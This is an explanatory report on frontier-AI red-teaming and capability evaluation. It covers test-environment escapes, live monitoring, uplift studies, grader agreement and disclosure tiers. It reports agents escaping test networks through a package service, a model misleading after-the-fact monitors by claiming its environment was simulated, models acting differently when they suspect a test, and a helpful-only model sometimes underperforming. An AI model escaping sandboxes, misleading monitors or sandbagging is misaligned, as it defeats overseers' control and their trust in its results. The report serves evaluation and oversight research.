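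Simulated tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure could therefore overstate how often they would do this to a real company, or understate it if they sometimes behaved well because they suspected a test.

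AISI wanted internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, but organisers can instead copy those tools into the closed network beforehand. OpenAI's package service was meant to do something similar, but it could reach the internet to fetch new packages, and agents used it to get out. A copy is much safer if the organisers disconnect it from the internet before the test begins.

A good simulation with copied tools is usually enough to measure an agent's ability. A live test makes sense when the organisers need to study something they can't build, and even then they should limit the agent to systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

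### Steps a reviewer could check

The organisations' corrections can be arranged in the order in which a test needs them.

| Step | What a reviewer could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Written authorisation | A signed document that names the targets, the permitted actions, the network limits and who is responsible for each control |
| Independent verification of isolation | Dated results from someone who did not build the environment, repeated after every change |
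| Live monitoring | Proof that the monitor blocked a harmless out-of-scope action that the organisers planted |
| Authority to stop | The name of a person on duty who can end every run, and the time this took in a rehearsal |
| Notice to those affected | A deadline, a list of contacts and a record of when each notice went out |

The model's instructions should match the authorisation. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the scope in each prompt and to phrase limits as orders. If someone has left a connection open, an order not to use the internet still applies, whereas a statement that there is no internet is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees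 on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access.

Anthropic asks its partners to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without an internet connection, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Confirming that tasks are solvable might have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI. But the partner does most of this checking itself, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone independent has repeated it. OpenAI reports that it is adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a single failure no longer lets a model escape, and is developing tools that use its own models to attack its test environments regularly.

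Anthropic now runs a live monitor on its internal cyber tests. The monitor blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is building live monitoring as well. OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the breach, which weakens this evidence.

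A model's written reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because they too accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. The live monitor caught it reliably. Organisers should therefore also watch what a model does on the network, whatever it writes about its intentions.

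OpenAI's alert on 27 June shows why someone must be able and willing to stop a test on incomplete evidence. Under the company's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Control over restarts matters just as much, because the tests that led to the breach had resumed only two days after staff found the compromised package service. A reviewer could ask who approved that restart and whether that person had seen all the earlier warnings.

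The corrections are least precise about notification. OpenAI has promised clearer notification procedures, but its August plans set no deadline. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell the organisations it had identified, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. Someone whose passwords an agent has copied needs to know within hours, even if the tester can't yet explain what happened. A contractor should warn its other clients just as quickly, because they may be running tests in the same faulty environment.

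METR thinks a fuller follow-up investigation should cover the conditions of the incident, the agents' reasoning, the causes in training and whether the planned corrections would work, according to The Decoder. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans a METR review, after which the same small non-profit would have investigated all three organisations. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

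### Halting and resuming the tests

On 23 July, Anthropic halted both internal and external cyber evaluations. The internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. The external tests of pre-release models had resumed under the new rules for partners by 31 August, after a halt of at most 39 days. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August.

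OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It has been approving work case by case, and did not automatically allow less risky cyber tests to continue.

Long halts also carry a risk, because a company that stops testing but keeps its release dates will know less about the models it releases. Developers use cyber tests to decide what protections a model needs, and OpenAI relies on them to judge whether a model has reached the company's High or Critical level. If the tests have to stop, any release that depends on them should wait.

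### A cyber test in the invented exercise

The developer in the invented exercise had listed cyberattacks as untested. While it repairs the biology safeguards, it hires a contractor to run 300 cyber tests in full simulation. The two companies sign a document that names the simulated network as the only target. Under it, the contractor is responsible for the environment and the developer for the instructions, and the duty officer at either company can stop all runs.

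A second firm checks the isolation and finds that one machine can still reach the internet. The contractor had opened the connection to install software and forgotten to close it. The contractor closes it and the second firm repeats the whole check, which adds two days.

The contractor then runs 30 trial tests, and the model stays within bounds in all of them. The true rate of out-of-bounds behaviour could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, from solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, the model would try to leave the network in about 26 of the remaining 270 runs, so the developer keeps the live monitor on.

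In run 140, the monitor blocks an attempt to contact an outside address. The developer's duty officer can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so she stops all testing. The logs later show that nothing left the network and that nobody outside needs a warning. The contractor still tells its other clients about the attempt that day because they use the same software.

The cause is a task with no solution. Correcting it and checking the other tasks would take longer than repairing the biology safeguards. The developer doesn't restart the test, and changes the cyberattack entry in its records from "untested" to "partly tested, 139 of 300 runs completed".

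## Judging what the results show

Steph Guerra of RAND took part in a small federal red-teaming exercise in which models answered questions about biological attacks. She remembers the answers as creative, useful, fluent and very confident. A biologist's alarm is a good reason to look more closely, but a wrong answer can be as fluent and confident as a right one. Before organisers can treat such an impression as a finding, they need a scoring scale, graders who apply it consistently and a comparison with what people could do without the model. They must also have decided what result would change their plans.

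### From impressions to scores

A rating scale is easier to use when each point describes something a grader can recognise. Two chemists may mean different things by "7 out of 10", but they are more likely to agree on whether an answer matches what a specialist would have supplied. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, its experts rated uplift and feasibility on standard scales, and the company described uplift by level of expertise, such as specialist or world-leading. Rating the two separately helps because a model can contribute a great deal to a plan that would still fail.

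Detailed marking schemes can reward thoroughness over usefulness. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that the company considers notable, although two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not think the model had become less capable. Someone who looked only at the scores might have thought the newer model was safer.

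People also tend to be poor judges of their own plans. Red-teamers guided Mythos 5 in writing attack scenarios, then graded the scenarios themselves and considered them largely feasible. In a separate Anthropic trial, five teams wrote plans with the model's help, and closer testing revealed critical gaps in every plan. The two exercises differed in other ways, so self-grading may only partly explain the contrasting results.

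Hong and colleagues, who ran the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, took steps to keep graders from knowing who had used a language model. Participants submitted samples under code names, two coordinators who did no grading collected them, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before measuring them. The team also wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group. After the trial ended, the team cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original. The analysts did not know which group this change would help, so they could not have chosen it to get a preferred result.

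Even careful graders disagree, and the percentage of matching verdicts can hide this. Suppose two graders in the invented exercise practise on 40 sample answers. Each passes four, but they have only one of those in common. They still give the same verdict on 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent, mainly because both fail the many bad answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

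κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Two graders who each passed 10 per cent of answers at random would match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These graders barely agree on what counts as usable help, so they should discuss the six disputed answers and clarify the standard before scoring any real attempts.

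Automated graders need the same check. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) used a jury of language models and tested whether each model gave consistent verdicts and whether the models agreed with one another. Agreement among models is less reassuring than agreement among people with different training, because the models may make the same mistakes.

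The scores also need a comparison with internet search. In the invented exercise, the helpful-only model gave substantial help in six of eight attempts, which met the threshold of four. If attempts with only a search engine and published papers reached the same standard in two of eight, that would suggest real uplift but not prove it. Even if the choice of tools made no difference and eight of the 16 attempts would have succeeded either way, chance would put six or more of those successes in the model group about 7 per cent of the time.

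The developer's rule is also flawed because it counts the model's successes without subtracting those that a search alone would have produced. If the search-only attempts had succeeded five times out of eight, the model would have added little, but its six successes would still have triggered the extra safeguards. A better rule would set a threshold for the difference in successes, although the developer would need far more than eight attempts with each set of tools to measure that difference well.

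### Missed dangers and false alarms

A test can miss a danger because the participants use the model poorly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. Whether poor use makes a test misleading depends on the threat model, because a real amateur might use the model just as badly but a group with a skilled user would not.

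Short tests that give a model no earlier work to build on can also underestimate it. Anthropic normally gave models two hours to design biological sequences. When it gave them 24 hours and eight scored reports from another model's earlier attempts, Mythos 5 improved on most measures.

Refusals are easy to mistake for inability. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on choosing and using biological software. The leading closed models often refused to answer, or a filter stopped them, especially when a question involved a risky subject. Counting these cases as wrong answers would have made the models look ignorant, so Lee and colleagues also looked at the models that answered nearly everything. Those models too did worse on realistic scenarios than on plain questions, which means refusals could not explain the whole drop.

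Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they measured how well models did alone on one virology task. Reporting refusals separately is safer. Using a helpful-only model avoids most of the problem, but perhaps not all. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions. Some models can also recognise a test and may then behave differently.

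False alarms often come from correct answers that are easy to find elsewhere, while others come from answers that only look correct. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models often gave participants quick, plausible but wrong answers. Chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5 found that it stated figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. The chemists could tell which figures were sound only by working them out again. A grader who doesn't do this will probably overrate the model.

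Expert testers can cause false alarms in another way, because when a strong team produces a strong plan, the organisers can't easily tell how much of it came from the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people who already knew more, and that participants had to use their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from speculation. To measure the model's contribution, organisers need similar teams working without it, which are expensive and hard to recruit.

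### What uplift studies have found

Uplift studies make this comparison directly, but their results differ widely.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices over eight weeks | Laboratory work | 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence with models, 6.6 per cent with the internet alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Biology questions and computer tasks | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
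| Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Groups of 8 to 10, for up to two days | Written plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's chemical trial of Mythos 5 | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with the internet alone | Work on a novel chemical agent | Significant uplift over the internet-only group |

The percentages in the laboratory trial are based on only nine successes, four with models and five without. Two more successes among the participants with models would have put that group ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend in the smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group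 without models, and they did so about six days sooner.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

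A short calculation shows what the trial could detect. Suppose models really doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

or roughly 320 people. The trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. By the same formula, groups of that size had an 80 per cent chance of detecting only a rise to about 22 per cent, more than three times the original rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

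"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean the models gave no help. But the trial is evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, because groups this size would almost certainly have shown a rise from 6.6 to 40 per cent. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift.

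A later analysis of the transcripts changed the explanation for the small effect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes work by SecureBio and RAND on a task that required participants to choose and join pieces of DNA. According to the original coding, 56 participants in the group with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task. Most therefore appeared to have failed at the bench for lack of practical skill.

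However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. The success rate for the laboratory work could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), compared with 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) under the original coding. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

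If participants struggled mainly because of poor manual skill, better written advice from newer models would help only a little, but it could help much more if bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues used models from about the same period, so newer models do not explain its much larger effect. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, usually did one longer task each. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts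 on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models.

The difference probably has more to do with the tasks. In the computer-based study, participants could often improve their scores by passing on the model's answers. In the laboratory, they had to recognise good advice and carry it out by hand, and failing one task prevented them from completing the sequence. Anthropic's acquisition trials were closer to the computer-based study, because participants wrote plans without having to carry them out. Those trials were small, but they helped persuade the company to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections.

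None of the studies covers every step towards an attack. Zhang and colleagues show that models can give novices much better access to specialist knowledge, while Hong and colleagues show that in 2025 this access did not readily lead to finished laboratory work. An organiser could make almost any model from that period look alarming by citing only the first study, or safe by citing only the second.

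More laboratory trials would help, but they are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In the METR post, the co-author suggests running a large trial perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model. This approach makes sense only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, so it would not work for open-weight models.

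### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially increase the team's chances of success. It also concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for replacing the scarce experts such work requires. These conclusions are compatible because a model can help experts work faster without replacing any of them.

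The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on a defensive problem. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them among the world's leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

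Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only six teams and all of them used the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The 72.5 days are also an estimate for a hypothetical case.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, the model matched top performers among 57 people from the top of the American job market.

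Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely proposed ideas that reviewers considered new, and it judged whole projects poorly. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carrying out steps it had already noticed were flawed, and it missed how small errors would add up. Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It expected real-world performance to lag behind test results, as it has seen in software engineering.

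A model that can't recover from serious errors is a poor substitute for a world-leading scientist. Anthropic also argued that good results still require people with scientific and language-model skills, but this is less reassuring for CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team that could hire them. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could reduce some of the model's weaknesses, such as inventing citations and forgetting constraints during long sessions.

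Anthropic also placed the burden of proof differently for its two thresholds. It said it would treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, unless it had compelling evidence otherwise. Under the same rule for CB-2, a model it described as near the border would probably have counted as having crossed it. Outsiders also can't easily check a borderline result, because Anthropic depends, as MCNAIR noted, on labour-intensive tests, which are hard for them to repeat.

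To its credit, Anthropic published the evidence against its own conclusion of "not crossed" and still added safeguards before releasing the model. Classifiers on Fable 5, the public version, restrict requests for advanced biology research and pass them to an older model. Only vetted users would get the full biological capabilities. The public product therefore has many of the precautions that a different verdict might have led to.

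The verdict may have mattered more for protecting the model from theft. Anthropic kept its existing security controls, but acknowledged that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model. The threshold's wording can reasonably be read to support "not crossed", but the evidence left the question more open than that label suggests. Anthropic said it held the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

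### The charge of "security theater"

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves the weight that companies and governments give it. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed cases from industry and the research literature and found significant open questions about what the term means and what role it could play in regulation. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

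"Red-teaming" can mean one expert's 10 hours with GPT-4 or Anthropic's whole set of trials for Mythos 5, and a reader who sees only the word can't tell which kind of testing was done. Companies also choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the model. They used to be able to rule out danger more simply, by showing that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. As METR points out, that argument no longer works for most of those benchmarks, so more now depends on judgement.

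Developers can answer part of this criticism by not treating red-teaming as a cure-all. Anthropic's policy, for example, is to combine expert red-teaming with automated tests, uplift trials and outside assessments, and a designated officer makes the final determination. But different tests can share a weakness. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 came from written work, computer tasks and expert opinion, none of which could show whether a novel design would work in a laboratory.

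Anthropic also argues that it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. The METR post similarly argues for developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since they take months to build and refine. This is a good answer to uncertainty about what a model can do, because the developer can act before settling the question. But the developer then relies more on the safeguards, and these can fail too. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber protections.

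Even when testers try many times to break a safeguard and fail, their results only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. It is therefore fair to call red-teaming theatre when a company reports that its testers found nothing but doesn't say how many attempts they made, how skilled they were and how large a danger they could have missed.

### Sixty attempts in the invented exercise

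The developer in the invented exercise has repaired the release candidate's biology safeguards and must now retest them. It decides in advance to make further repairs if any attempt gets substantial help from the model. Five biologists, including the South African, whose licence has now arrived, each make 12 one-hour attempts with the model specialists' assistance, and all 60 fail.

If 60 attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.049, so a true success rate of about 5 per cent is consistent with 60 failures at the 95 per cent confidence level. To lower this upper limit to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 attempts without a success.

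A safeguard that fails on 5 per cent of attempts would not stop a persistent attacker. Someone who made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance of failing every time is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. The developer therefore sets its monitoring to flag accounts that keep returning to the same blocked subject.

The attempts are also unlikely to be fully independent, because each biologist tends to repeat familiar approaches. If a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between biologists, the 60 attempts provide about as much information as 19 independent ones (60 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) ≈ 19), and the limit rises to about 15 per cent. More biologists making fewer attempts each would have given a better estimate for the same number of hours.

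Neither limit covers a method that nobody has thought of yet, like the one the model specialists found in the first round. The developer's rule still allows it to release the model with additional classifiers and monitoring, and it does. In the exercise file, the developer writes "no successes in 60 attempts by five people; a true rate of 5 to 15 per cent not ruled out" instead of "safeguards effective".

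## Deciding what to publish, share in confidence and withhold

The developer in the invented exercise now has a file of results and has to decide who may read each part. Outsiders need enough detail to check whether the developer was right to release the model, but publishing too much could help the kind of person the tests were about. The developer can publish some parts and restrict others, because much of what a critic needs, such as the number of attempts, is of little use to an attacker.

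### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information from biological red-team exercises, benchmarks and uplift studies into three tiers. An asterisk marks an item whose tier can change depending on the result.

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, public benchmark methods and results, limitations |
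| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers, key suppliers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, a general account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
| Private | The developer, and others who need the information to act, such as national security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*, specialised training data, private datasets |

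Under the Forum's cautious default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard. Developers can often publish part of a sensitive item, such as an example question with the name of the virus removed.

Whether developers should publish a model's name can depend on the test result. They would normally publish it, but the Forum advises them to leave it out if a test finds a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum makes an exception for models that are already public, because naming one gives outside security experts a chance to help.

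The drawback of this flexibility is that an attentive reader can infer a bad result from a short report if developers publish example tasks and detailed findings only when the results are mild. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the tests which items it will publish whatever the results. The research question, the number of testers and the hours they worked would be good candidates.

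Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The Forum gives two reasons: the results suggest there is less to hide, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

If weak elicitation made a capable model look harmless, the claim of safety would be wrong, and a detailed report would describe tasks that the model can help with. But outsiders are more likely to spot weak elicitation if they can read how the developer did it, and a false claim of safety is probably more dangerous than a report that describes those tasks.

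The Forum's experts disagreed most openly about elicitation methods. Many wanted developers to publish them, since a low score means little without them. Others worried that describing how testers enhanced a model would teach attackers to do the same. The Forum found too little agreement to put the methods in the public tier. It suggests that developers publish the hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools, and share the rest only within trusted networks.

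Specific vulnerabilities start in the private tier, but a developer may share one more widely after fixing it or after a period set in advance. The Forum gives 12 months as an example, while Longpre and colleagues suggested 90 days in their proposal for protecting independent researchers. Neither a fix nor a waiting period does much to protect an open-weight model, because people can keep running the old version. One developer's fix also doesn't protect rivals whose models have the same weakness, so the developer should tell those rivals well before it tells the public.

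### A working precedent in *Science*

Biologists have already tried tiered release. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers described a weakness in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders (Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). The team worked with suppliers to improve the software before publication. The improved versions still missed about 3 per cent of the sequences that seemed most likely to work, so the full data remained hazardous.

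The journal published the paper without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds these in tiers based on how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and experts review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when it stops being hazardous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

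AI developers could most usefully copy the use of a separate custodian to decide who may check the work. Wittmann and colleagues no longer make that decision, so they can't turn away a critic, whereas an AI developer that runs its own trusted network can refuse access to one.

The precedent has limits. IBBIS looks after the data from one paper, whereas a custodian for AI tests would receive new material with every major release and would need experts to review the requests. The screening paper also reported a weakness in other organisations' software, while an AI developer would hand over evidence about its own product shortly before or after launch.

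### The STREAM standard and attestation

The three tiers help a developer decide where information should go, but a reader can't use them to check whether a public report is complete enough to judge. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for this, with 28 criteria in six groups. They first consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

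| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which actor and ability the test concerns, which scores would matter, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the effort to bring out its best performance |
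| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did, who they were and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, the time available to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

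Several of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single test is subject to all of them. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

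STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a badly flawed test could earn full marks if the developer described it clearly enough. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the score to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Many of the criteria also suit red-teaming, but a red-team report would need further details, such as the testers' instructions and the rule for stopping.

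STREAM relies on attestation for details too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the withheld information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, says so in its report, and prints a statement from that party. A developer that does this loses no marks for the omission.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. A statement that an institute received some files shows only that the developer sent them. A useful attestation would list what the reviewers read, which results they checked, whether they agreed and what they could not examine, and it should disclose who paid for the review. OpenAI's earlier assurance to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings was weaker than such an attestation, because OpenAI was vouching for itself.

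Software might eventually help check withheld results. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes a developer's own evaluation report, which is only as reliable as the developer, from one that outsiders can verify. None of the three vendors it examined signs its evaluation results cryptographically, and it says that signed results still require research. A signature could show that nobody had changed a score after the test, but human reviewers would still have to read the withheld material to judge whether the test was any good.

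### What three model reports left out

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three reports had come out that spring, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then settled their differences with the third. The three researchers also invited each company's safety team to object.

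Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met at all. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, used its recommended version and found an improvement that readers of OpenAI's report would have missed, with o3 scoring 44 per cent and o1 35.

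Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, telling readers that the model is about as good as an expert would give them a very different idea of the risk than telling them it is better than the last Gemini.

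None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Opus 4 report, for instance, mentioned a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether they tested simple recall or complex planning. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold examples for security reasons and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons.

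Neither reason explains the third omission very well. A developer that writes "we would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten experts on two of these tests" tells an attacker almost nothing. Reed and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole and find it hard to commit to a rule beforehand. They ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer could revise later.

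Other reviewers have been less strict. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that an Anthropic system card included its testing setup, human and AI baselines, and score thresholds. A card can include all of these and still do poorly on STREAM, which also requires enough detail to judge them.

### The Mythos 5 system card against the same criteria

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 does well in some of the six groups. STREAM was not designed for the expert exercises that influenced Anthropic most, but its questions still apply to them.

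On threat relevance, the card describes the actor behind CB-2 and gives the score Anthropic would consider notable on a long virology task. On grading, it discloses that red-teamers scored their own attack scenarios, so readers can discount the favourable marks. On elicitation, Anthropic says it used a helpful-only version of the model, admits that version's weaknesses and gives the time allowed for designing biological sequences.

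Anthropic's baselines were uneven. It had a sizeable human comparison group for one sequence task, but only three chemists working without the model in the chemical trial and no team working without it in the crop-disease exercise. For that exercise, it instead gave the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. STREAM allows such a substitute if the report explains it and its uncertainties.

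Anthropic's interpretation of the results is both the best and the worst part. It set out the evidence against its own verdict, which few companies have an incentive to do. But it weighed strengths against weaknesses without a rule for which combination of results would have meant "crossed". Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2 suggests that the problem remained in November.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card is clearer on one point because it separates the biology tests for High from those for Critical. Under STREAM, a company should also report how long it had to consider its results. OpenAI had four days to consider SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which readers know because SecureBio published its own report with the dates. SecureBio says in a statement of its principles that it plans to keep publishing such reports when this helps transparency and integrity.

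### What the law requires and what companies may redact

Until recently, a developer could leave out whatever it liked. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) now has a safety chapter that applies, according to the European Commission, only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Under this chapter, these companies are to give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must also publish a summary, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

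The Code's separate transparency chapter covers technical documentation, which companies must keep for at least ten years after a model's release. The chapter also recommends publishing this documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

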